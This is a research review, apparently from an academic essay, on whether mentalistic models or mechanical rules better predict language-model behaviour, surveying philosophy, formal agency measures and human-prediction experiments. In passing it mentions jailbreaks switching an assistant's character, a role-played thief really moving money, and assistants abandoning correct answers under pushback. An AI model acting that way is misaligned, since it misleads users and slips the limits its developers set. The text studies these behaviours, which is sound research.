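An actor who plays Macbeth wants to perform well and has beliefs about Macbeth. If role-play requires such mental states, the proposal only moves them from the character to whoever is playing it. Shanahan and colleagues deny that anyone is playing the character. They say it is "role-play all the way down", with no agenda behind the characters, and admit that the metaphor wrongly suggests a human actor who has studied a part. But without an actor, "role-play" explains less than it seemed to. We can predict when a human actor will drop the role because we know what actors want. If there is only a network whose output fits a character, we have to learn from its training and past behaviour when its output will stop fitting.

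Some activities are also hard to fake without doing them. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) gives the example of a chess program, which actually plays chess. The paper argues that calling an assistant's conversation a mere simulation assumes that real conversation requires consciousness and lived intention, which is the point in dispute. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar concession about actions. They say that if an agent can send email or use a bank account, the difference between acting for itself and playing at it starts to look moot. A model playing a thief might really transfer someone's money, so the word "role" could mislead people into expecting its actions to be as harmless as a stage actor's.

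Users may also find it hard to keep the fiction in mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, observe that people joke with chatbots, confide in them and sometimes fall in love with them, and that scientists routinely ask what models know. Shanahan and colleagues offered role-play as a way to counter this, because they feared that vulnerable users who took a chatbot's feelings literally could be manipulated. This difficulty makes the role-play account less useful as advice, though it doesn't show that the account is false. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the fiction is needed for every mental state. They think we can attribute beliefs and desires literally, if provisionally, because these concepts are undemanding, but that we should be more careful with consciousness.

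### Chatbots as props

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, describes a fiction that needs no actor. On this account, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless because nobody intended anything by it, but users make believe that it means something, using the text as a prop. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, Caesar has been stabbed in the play, regardless of what the farmer who grew the banana intended. The chatbot's character likewise belongs to the user's game of make-believe and is distinct from the software.

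People can learn real facts from such games. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine Italy as a boot, and can then find the town on a map. Mallory thinks we treat a pocket calculator the same way when we take the marks on its screen as an answer to our question. "Siri says the film is on at 8pm" is literally false on this view, but people can still use it to get to the cinema on time.

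Mallory uses the account to defend Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary. Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, reported that she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if the secretary had believed a new kind of intelligent being was interested in her private life, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory thinks she was more probably playing along and wanted some privacy, as a theatregoer may cry at a death on stage without believing it is real.

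Mallory accepts that some users are deluded, but argues that make-believe explains most chatbot use more plausibly than mass delusion does. This leaves out a third possibility, that many users literally believe the assistant knows things and are right in the undemanding sense that Grzankowski and colleagues defend.

Fictionalism also gives little guidance on which make-believe will predict well. A user could play the same game with a Ouija board and learn nothing. Mallory attributes the difference to how the prop works, arguing that a calculator's outputs reliably match those of the mathematical function, and that a chatbot's reliability depends on its design and training data. So a user who imagines that a chatbot is an honest expert has to look outside the fiction to find out whether it will keep behaving like one.

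### Two minds or four

Keeling and Street compare chatbots with the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons, in which players speak and act as invented characters. In their example, Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who dislikes having bards at court and snaps at Cadenza the Bard whenever he speaks out of turn. Callum plays Cadenza, who follows the Queen everywhere and answers every question with a rambling treatise on the meaning of life.

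Suppose Cadenza interrupts the Queen. An onlooker can predict the Queen's response from the Queen's own mind: she can't stand bards who speak out of turn, so she will snap at him. This onlooker's model contains four minds, the two players' and the two characters'. Another onlooker might reason that Roberta wants to keep the game going and believes the Queen would snap, so Roberta will make her snap. This model contains only the players' minds, and the Queen's temper appears in it as something Roberta has beliefs about. While the game runs smoothly, the two models make the same predictions.

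Keeling and Street prefer the two-mind model, partly because it predicts as well as the four-mind model with fewer minds. They also find that it works in more circumstances. If Roberta makes the Queen do something grossly out of character, Callum may stop playing and remind her of the rules. We can predict this from Callum's desire to sustain the pretence, but not from Cadenza's mind, because Cadenza doesn't know that he is in a game. The four-mind model includes Callum too, so it could give the same explanation, but the characters' minds would add nothing to it. The players' minds also explain why the Queen may have Roberta's sense of humour.

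If a chat assistant were like Cadenza, we should find the player and predict the player's behaviour instead. Keeling and Street consider two possible players. One is the user, who might be inventing the character alone, as the castaway Chuck does with Wilson, a volleyball with a painted face, in the film *Cast Away*. But if Chuck's brother joined him and each made psychological predictions about Wilson, nothing the ball did would bring them into agreement. By contrast, two users who disagree about whether an assistant will refuse a request can send the request, and both will learn the same thing from the reply.

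Keeling and Street reject the other possible player, the network, because several models may contribute to a single conversation and because they see no coherent psychology in the network apart from its characters. Outside dialogue, for example, even a post-trained model may produce machine-formatted data that makes no sense as a person's behaviour. They conclude that, if interpretationism is right, the character plausibly has a mind, so a chat would contain two minds, as the game does, with one of them belonging to the character.

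Their robustness test also raises a problem for this conclusion. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around an assistant's training, can change the assistant's character in a single turn. The old character's beliefs and desires may not predict this change, just as Cadenza's don't predict Callum's interruption, but facts about the network might. Those facts needn't amount to a mind, so the most robust model of a chat could consist of one human mind and a mechanism. The character's psychology would then be a convenient summary of what the mechanism usually does. Keeling and Street accept part of this argument. They say a jailbreak may replace one character with another, and that if a user only tells a model "You are a pirate", the instruction and the model's training to predict text explain the pirate talk well enough.

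### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers offers a vocabulary for predicting a system's behaviour without assuming interpretationism. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour, by some suitable method, as that of a system that believes it. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretationists would accept this as a definition of belief itself, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. An interpretationist and a representationalist can therefore agree that an assistant quasi-believes that ethanol boils at about 78 °C and quasi-desires to be accurate, and both will expect it to defend the figure.

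A state may count as a quasi-belief because it shows up in an assistant's answers to direct questions, yet have no effect when the assistant writes a program or plans an experiment. Calling the state a quasi-belief rather than a belief therefore doesn't make it any safer to predict behaviour from it. Chalmers thinks that current models are consistent enough to have a great many quasi-beliefs, except where their behaviour is too unstable. Users still have to find those exceptions by testing. The word can also mislead if people start using it to mean that models have only imitation beliefs, because it was supposed to leave open whether models have real ones.

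### Threads, instances and personas

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers wants the bearer of a quasi-belief to be a single system that really processes the user's words and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, and has coherent quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires that match the ones it appears to have. The weights fit poorly because they stay the same during a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different ones. A particular machine also fits poorly, since it may handle many conversations at once and only part of each. An instance fits well unless the company switches models mid-conversation, for example to send a hard question to a model that reasons at greater length. Chalmers therefore chooses the thread, which is the series of instances that successively handle the same conversation.

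Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models brings in a new mind. As a network processes each token, it stores numbers that it can use when processing later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 tokens). Some of the information they carry works like an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and they found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began.

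Suppose that the company switches models after the words "His hunger". The new model processes those words with its own parameters, so it may form a different plan and end the line with "habit". If the conversation only moves to another machine running the same model, that machine recomputes nearly the same numbers and the plan survives. It is therefore reasonable to attribute knowledge of what the user has said to the thread, because both models can read it in the transcript, but not to attribute unwritten plans to it.

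Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas. According to the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of an instance during which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the Assistant to Aura contains two minds in succession. This gives each mind a coherent set of values. Goldstein and Lederman predict instances by assuming that they want to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue any goals in the prompt. Nobody would expect Aura on that assumption. One objection to the instance-persona view is that Aura can still draw on everything the Assistant was told. Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head, also kept his memories, and most people think he remained the same person.

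On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produce a persona wherever it appears in a given model. If a user loses the account where they talked to a persona called Aura, and later gets the same model to produce Aura again, they have to some extent found the same Aura. But the two Auras share no memories, and could hold contradictory beliefs if different users told them different things. The view also requires personas to be distinct and repeatable. To argue that they are, Beckmann and Butlin cite research on persona vectors, which are patterns of activations that correspond to character traits.

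Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona lasts through a conversation by returning to the Qwen model that had called itself a ghost. They kept every word of the conversation but shifted the numbers stored during the model's own earlier turns towards the Assistant. When asked again who it was, the model said "language model" ten times out of ten. Someone with only the transcript would have predicted the ghost both before and after the edit. Beckmann and Butlin call the experiment preliminary. Nobody edits these numbers in ordinary use, so a user's transcript is normally a better guide than this result suggests.

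They don't choose between the instance and the two persona views, and they allow that there may be no single correct answer. A user who only wants predictions can attribute each mental state to a different bearer. If an assistant gives the same boiling point for ethanol in every new conversation, it makes sense to attribute the belief about the boiling point to the model. A tendency to back down under pressure may belong to the Assistant, and could disappear if the user asks the model to play a stubborn chemistry professor. The information that this user has objected twice belongs only to the instance.

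## Formal tests of whether a mentalistic model beats a mechanical one

Two people can agree about whose behaviour they are predicting and still predict it in different ways. One user might think that the Assistant knows most answers and wants to give correct ones, and so expect it to stand by a right answer and withdraw a wrong one. Another might use the mechanical rule that the Assistant backs down when an objection is forceful and otherwise repeats itself. Each model can probably account for the conversations its user has already seen.

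To find out which model is the better tool, the users can write down predictions for new conversations and see whose come true more often. They can also compare how long each model is, including any list of exceptions, and how much work it takes to use. The rule about forceful objections only requires reading the objection, whereas the first user has to find out whether the ethanol figure is correct. Finally, they can check what each model predicts when someone changes only one thing. If the same forceful objection follows a right answer in one conversation and a wrong answer in another, only the first user expects different replies.

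*Discovering Agents* uses interventions of this kind to define an agent as something that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

### Compression at a tolerable error rate

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a picture of 900 dots to relate a description's accuracy to its length. A program prints alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots, producing five black bars, and random noise flips some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A message that describes the bars and lists the wrong dots can be shorter. An efficient code needs about 420 bits to list the wrong dots if one in ten is wrong, and about 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett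 counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description.

A simple pattern that ignores the exceptions is often good enough. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder on each bet. Both can get rich, and Jones may get richer because he can place more bets. Which pattern is better to use depends on how much errors cost and how much calculation the bettor can do.

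Dennett's larger example is a chess program built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Applying the rule to trillions of cells would give the next chess move with certainty. Someone who realises that the cells are playing chess can work out a likely move in their head, but will sometimes be wrong.

A language model's parameters likewise give the exact probability of every next token, so a mentalistic model can only beat them by being shorter and needing less computation. A rule like the one about forceful objections is harder to beat, since it is also short and needs little computation.

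### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate which stance to take toward a system. An observer watches the system receive inputs and produce outputs, one step at a time. A device hypothesis is a rule that maps the inputs and outputs so far directly to the next output. An agent hypothesis attributes a goal to the system, and the observer predicts the next output by working out which action would best achieve that goal, allowing for some rate of mistakes.

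The observer considers many devices and many agents at once. Each candidate has a weight, and the observer takes the weighted average of the probabilities that the candidate devices gave to the behaviour that actually occurred. Call this D, and call the same average for the agents A. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

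Length comes in through the weights. One option is to halve a candidate's weight for every extra bit it takes to describe.

To do the calculation, the observer has to decide where the system begins and ends, record its inputs and outputs, and list the candidate rules and goals with their weights. For the agent side, the observer also needs a model of the environment, because nobody can work out the best route to a goal without one.

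Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. The candidate agents each wanted to reach one of the balloons, while the devices reacted only to their last move and whatever was in front of them. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the test strongly favoured the device hypothesis. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the test favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. The test also favoured the agent hypothesis when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

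When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave "device" a probability of 0.92. But both hypotheses predicted its moves slightly worse than giving all four directions equal odds would have. A high probability therefore means only that one hypothesis did better than the other, and both may be poor. In another run, the triangle changed its target partway. The calculation favored the device hypothesis when it assumed that each agent keeps a single goal, but favored the agent hypothesis once it allowed goals to change. That assumption matters for language models because a user can change the task, or even the persona, mid-conversation.

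### An example with twenty choices

Suppose the two users compare their models on 20 new conversations. The agent model, which assumes that the Assistant wants to be accurate, assigns a probability of 0.8 to what the Assistant does in each conversation. The device model, which bases its predictions on forceful objections, assigns 0.6. The likelihood ratio is (0.8/0.6)^20, or about 315, in favour of the agent model.

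The agent model is also more complex, so suppose it starts at odds of 1 to 100, which corresponds to a description about 6.6 bits longer. The final odds are then 315 to 100, or about 3 to 1, which makes the agent model about 76% likely if one of the two is right. Because its small advantage in each conversation accumulates, the odds would have been almost exactly even after 16 conversations and would be nearly 1,000 to 1 after 40.

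These figures overstate the evidence for the agent model, because a model that gives its favoured outcome a probability of 0.8 should be wrong about one time in five. Suppose each conversation has two possible outcomes, and the agent model gives the right one the higher probability in 16 of 20 conversations, while the device model does so in 12. With the misses included, the likelihood ratio is only about 32, and the final odds are about 3 to 1 against the agent model. The users should also avoid testing 20 rewordings of one question, because these may provide little more evidence than a single conversation.

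### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Does it want the cheese? To answer, we need to know what a mouse that wants cheese would do, and it needn't be perfect at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that such a mouse could have. For each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.)

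For a single decision, this makes the probability p_β of an action proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β describes how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At zero it moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more consistently. The score for maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log p_β(action) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the average is over what the mouse actually does. If there are several decisions, we add their terms. The best-fitting β for this mouse gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing scores log 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19.

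A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MEG doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. An observer who doesn't know the goal can search through a class of possible goals and take the highest score.

MEG compares a goal with chance, so a high score doesn't show that an agent model beats a mechanical one. A reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would predict this mouse just as well. An experimenter could tell the two models apart by putting the smell on one side and the cheese on the other. A mouse that wants cheese should eventually learn to ignore the smell.

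MacDermott and colleagues describe several other limits. Computing MEG requires trying out different behaviours in the environment, so recordings aren't enough. The calculation may also be infeasible in large environments. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer measures. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. The observer needs to measure an outcome beyond the text, such as whether a program the model wrote runs.

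Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. If there are two mice, each one's best move may depend on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that such scores only measure how well a formal model fits a system, and are not objective. This is a serious problem for anyone asking whether the mouse really has a goal, but someone choosing a tool for prediction only needs the fit to hold up in new cases.

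### The objection that any behaviour can be rationalised

A mentalistic model can fit any behavior if its user adds enough assumptions about what the Assistant believes. For example, someone who thinks the Assistant wants to be accurate may see it withdraw a correct boiling point after an objection. They can still explain this by saying that the Assistant briefly took the objector for a chemist.

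Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They divide an agent into a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, even if only by ignoring the reward. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd ones are very simple. One is that the agent wants only to do exactly what it does at each moment. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, an Assistant that wants to be wrong and is perfectly bad at getting what it wants gives the same answers as one that wants to be right and is good at it.

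Wilder, who studies how language models make decisions, replies that we need a standard of rationality for what an agent should believe given its information and how it should act on those beliefs. Researchers have begun to test language models' apparent beliefs against such a standard. We can also require the user to make predictions in advance. For example, a user who claims that the Assistant defers to chemists should predict that it will back down more often when people say they are chemists. The extra assumption also makes the user's explanation longer, which counts against it. We can't predict what a system will do in a new situation by assuming that it wants to do exactly what it did yesterday. MacDermott and colleagues exclude this sort of goal by leaving the system's own actions out of the outcomes it might want.

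These replies don't rule out the hypothesis that the Assistant tries to be wrong and fails, because that hypothesis predicts the same behavior in every case as the hypothesis that it tries to be right. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the Assistant, but it would matter to someone who wanted to satisfy its desires. Armstrong and Mindermann were worried about this problem for machines that try to work out what humans want.

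It also matters how the new cases differ from the old ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each affects its usual patients. Someone then uses it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. The paper constructs two sets of beliefs that fit all the earlier data equally well but favour different treatments for the new patients, so an observer who has only seen the AI's past behaviour can't tell which treatment it will choose. In other cases the observer can rule out a choice, especially if many of the earlier patients already had that blood pressure.

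### Choosing the mechanical rival

Suppose someone finds a new mechanical rule, as short as the one about forceful objections, that gives each of the 20 replies a probability of 0.75. The likelihood ratio in the original example then falls from 315 to less than 4, and the final odds are about 27 to 1 against the agent model, even though the Assistant's replies are the same. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference.

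The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. "It wants to be accurate" is a short description for people because they already know how wanting and believing work together, but a programmer would have to spell this out. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the difference in length between two programming languages can be arbitrarily large. If any program can count as a device, one of the devices is a program that contains the goal and a planner. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that planner. They suggest weakening this effect by also penalizing programs for the time they take to run.

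These points limit what a comparison can show, but they don't make it arbitrary. If the agent model beats the rule about forceful objections, a user who has only those two models should prefer the agent model, even if someone later discovers a better rule. Someone who claims that language models in general are best understood as agents has to test that claim against the best mechanical rules available, including ones based on what is common in the training data. Claims that a mechanical model is best also need to be tested against strong agent models, as the example of the triangle that changed its target illustrates.

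Sometimes neither model may be better than the other. Dennett thinks two interpretations of the same person could predict her equally well over the long run and still disagree about crucial decisions, and no deeper fact would show which is right.

### Applications to language models

Most formal work on language models tries to identify a model's goal or measure how fully it pursues a given one. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a range of possible reward functions from a model's behaviour and treats a wide range as a sign that the goal is ambiguous. *Learning from Failures* (2025) gives extra attention to failures in order to narrow the possibilities. Both assume that there is a reward function to recover, so neither tests whether a mechanical model would predict better.

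Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. Their score is:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a tool that measured heights with some error. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model could measure a single block when that was its only task, and calculated how tall a tower it should be able to build with that accuracy. Most models fell short because they took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" only partly helped.

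The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. It is also unclear whether "not trying hard" is the best explanation. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short. That explanation would predict the same shortage of measurements and also suggest what to change.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes written as text. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change its performance. This favours a mentalistic explanation, that GPT-OSS-20B wants to reach the goal square, over a crude mechanical rule such as "usually move right".

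But a desire to reach the goal square doesn't explain everything GPT-OSS-20B did. When the maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer who knew that keys in written puzzles usually have a purpose might have expected this, whether they attributed it to a belief that the key was useful or to a habit learned from text.

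Everitt and colleagues compare the models with random play and with full use of their abilities, and Arghal and colleagues compare theirs with the best possible route. Unlike Orseau and colleagues in the triangle case, neither group scores a mechanical rule on the same decisions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small grid worlds. Applying it to a chat assistant would require lists of plausible goals and mechanical rules, with every entry precise enough to give a probability to what the assistant does next.

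## Experiments on how well people predict language models

A mentalistic model that does well in a formal comparison will still only help people who can apply it well. People also have habits that the formal tests leave out, formed over a lifetime of predicting each other, such as assuming that anyone who can do calculus can add. Several experiments test whether these habits lead to correct predictions about AI systems.

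In most of these experiments, people predict a system's competence, meaning whether it will get something right, such as the boiling point of ethanol. In a few, they predict its conduct, meaning what it will do when it has a choice, such as whether it will refuse a request, flatter the user or stick to an answer. A user could know exactly how often an assistant is right about chemistry and still have no idea whether it will back down when someone objects.

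### Generalising from one answer to another

Nobody can test a model on every question, so people ask it a few and guess how it would do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalisation function. It takes a question, the model's answer to it and a second question, and returns how likely a person thinks the model is to get the second question right after seeing that answer.

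To measure this function, Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed the participants how a model had answered a different question, and asked them to estimate again for the first one. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law exams to logic puzzles, and the survey didn't name a model.

In a pilot, most pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. For example, people infer nothing about arithmetic from a right answer about a television sitcom. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran the main survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples of people generalising.

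BERT was then trained on these examples to estimate the human generalisation function. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, it correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time. People's generalisations are therefore fairly regular. People also react more to wrong answers than to right ones. For instance, BERT predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colours would lower people's expectations in chemistry, but that a right answer would hardly raise them.

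These habits can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never make a mistake in arithmetic. One can do nothing else, and people soon learn to use it only for arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. People who see it succeed at the harder subject will trust it with the easier one, so more of the answers they get from it will be wrong. The real model Llama-2 70B made errors of this kind. For example, it calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem that people expected it to solve after seeing that success.

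Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their right and wrong answers matched estimates of what people expected. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for a user who relied on a model when they were at least 50% confident in it. For a user who needed to be 99% confident because errors had serious consequences, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, scored highest (0.392).

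The second result suggests only that people were slightly worse at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is roughly the average doubt people have about the questions a model gets wrong. That doubt was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. These figures rely on BERT's estimates of people's expectations, not on choices people made while using the models. Because the score adjusts for how many errors each model makes, it also doesn't show that GPT-4 would make more harmful mistakes in total.

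Researchers can generalise in the same way. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses studies that use language models in place of human participants. It warns that when a model answers like a person on one task, researchers may expect it to do so on related tasks, as they would if it were a person.

### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people generalise using an "ability model", which assumes that everyone has a single level of ability in a subject and every task has a single level of difficulty. Suppose a strong pupil gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 80% and 10%. The weak pupil is 20 times as likely to fail an easy question, but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one, so failing an easy question is strong evidence of low ability. Passing a hard question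 is strong evidence of high ability, because the strong pupil is six times as likely to do it.

The ability model works well for pupils, but someone who applies it to an AI system also has to know what that system finds difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people partly substitute what humans find difficult:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

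Here λ runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project human difficulty at all, to 1, for someone who relies on it completely.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school tests, and measured difficulty by the share of adults who got each question wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, compared with 67% for the adults. But it missed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including those that almost every adult got right.

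Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of being right, which was very close to its actual accuracy. But their forecasts fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, when they should have stayed level. As the ability model predicts, people also raised their forecasts more after seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

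As difficulty rose, forecasts for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as forecasts for a person. People may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. However, among those predicting a person, the forecasts of the most optimistic tenth fell about as gently as the forecasts for ChatGPT, so participants may instead have thought of ChatGPT as someone very good at mathematics.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this habit irrational. A user who knows little about a system needs some starting point, and learning about every task separately would take a long time. How much harm the habit does depends on the system. Current models rarely fail at school mathematics, so expecting them to find the easy questions easy does little harm. The habit matters more near the limits of what a model can do, if the tasks it fails there still aren't the ones people find hard.

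### Whether experience corrects the forecast

A user who starts with the wrong expectations might learn better ones by seeing results. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by having people assign 60 mathematics problems to a human or an AI system and showing them after each problem whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both. Participants then decided who should handle a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems. The best decision was to give the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI system.

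The ability model makes this decision hard to reach. Under that model, an AI system that beats humans on hard problems has more ability, so it should beat them on easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore expected people to use the system for everything or for nothing. They also expected the error to be less common when the system seemed less human. One group saw "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its replies, and the other saw a "black box".

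In a sample of 117 people, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI system every problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best decision, compared with 73% in the black-box group. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box group was also less likely to give the system every problem, but no more likely to make the best decision. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which problems humans found hard, so they labelled the problems more clearly the second time. Only the smaller sample therefore shows an improvement in decisions. Giving the system every problem was also a fairly small mistake, since it would yield about 13 right answers out of 20 on average, against about 14 for the best division.

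Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a store of answers that people have checked, so it typically fails by giving good advice on a different question. In one case, a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install a car seat and one about brands of baby food would be equally useless, but the baby food answer would be much stranger, because a person might have misheard the question as one about installation.

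The experiment showed 905 current or expectant parents three helpful chatbot answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable mistakes for 451 parents and strange mistakes for the other 454. Strange mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than understandable ones. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second. Only about 15 people in the first group (3.3%) and 6 in the second (1.3%) used the chatbot within three weeks, so the evidence on actual use is weak.

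If a human adviser answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, we would doubt that they were listening at all. Dewey's strange mistakes were much weaker evidence about the quality of its other answers, most of which users rated as very useful. But Dewey retrieves stored text, whereas a system that writes its own answers might make strange mistakes for reasons that also affect its other answers.

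### Predicting what a model will choose

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, studied conduct, using economic decisions that depend on what the chooser wants. They had 300 people make nine such decisions, then predict what GPT-4o would choose on average when told to decide for a busy user. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus. Four of the decisions show the pattern:

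| Decision | People's average choice | Average forecast for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number from 0 to 100, where the closest to two-thirds of the average wins | 51 | 49 | 24 |

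In all nine decisions, the average forecast was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. People also expected GPT-4o to share their tastes. Someone who bet ten tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would bet about four more. Generous people also predicted more generosity in a decision they had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

Attributing a character trait to GPT-4o would not have solved the problem, because it gave away nearly twice as much as people did but cooperated far less often. An observer who saw how much it gave might have called it generous and wrongly expected it to cooperate. GPT-4o had to choose without first writing out any reasoning, and newer models may choose differently.

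People don't always expect a model to act as a human would. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the number game from the last row of the table in groups of three. The more reasoning a player expects from the others, the lower the number they should choose. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose zero mentioned the models' reasoning ability and, more surprisingly, their willingness to cooperate.

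Both models, 2023 versions, had in fact chosen 50. The students' misjudgement did not hurt their results, because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who both choose 50. A player who looked only at whether they had won would have had no reason to change their view of the models. Such a view can also go out of date quickly. The prediction that models reason further than people do was a bad one for the 2023 models but would have been good for GPT-4o, which chose 24 on average in the other experiment.

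None of these experiments had people predict whether a model would refuse, flatter or persist. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) studies persistence, but with language models as the predictors. It measures how often a model abandons correct answers in different academic subjects when a user pushes back. The average rates of other models modestly predicted the subjects in which a given model would give way most (a correlation of 0.37). Even the most generous method of asking a model to predict itself did worse than a forecast made without consulting it. A user who wants to know whether an assistant will stick to its correct answers in chemistry may therefore learn more from how other assistants behave than from asking that assistant.

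### Whether people are easier to predict than AI systems

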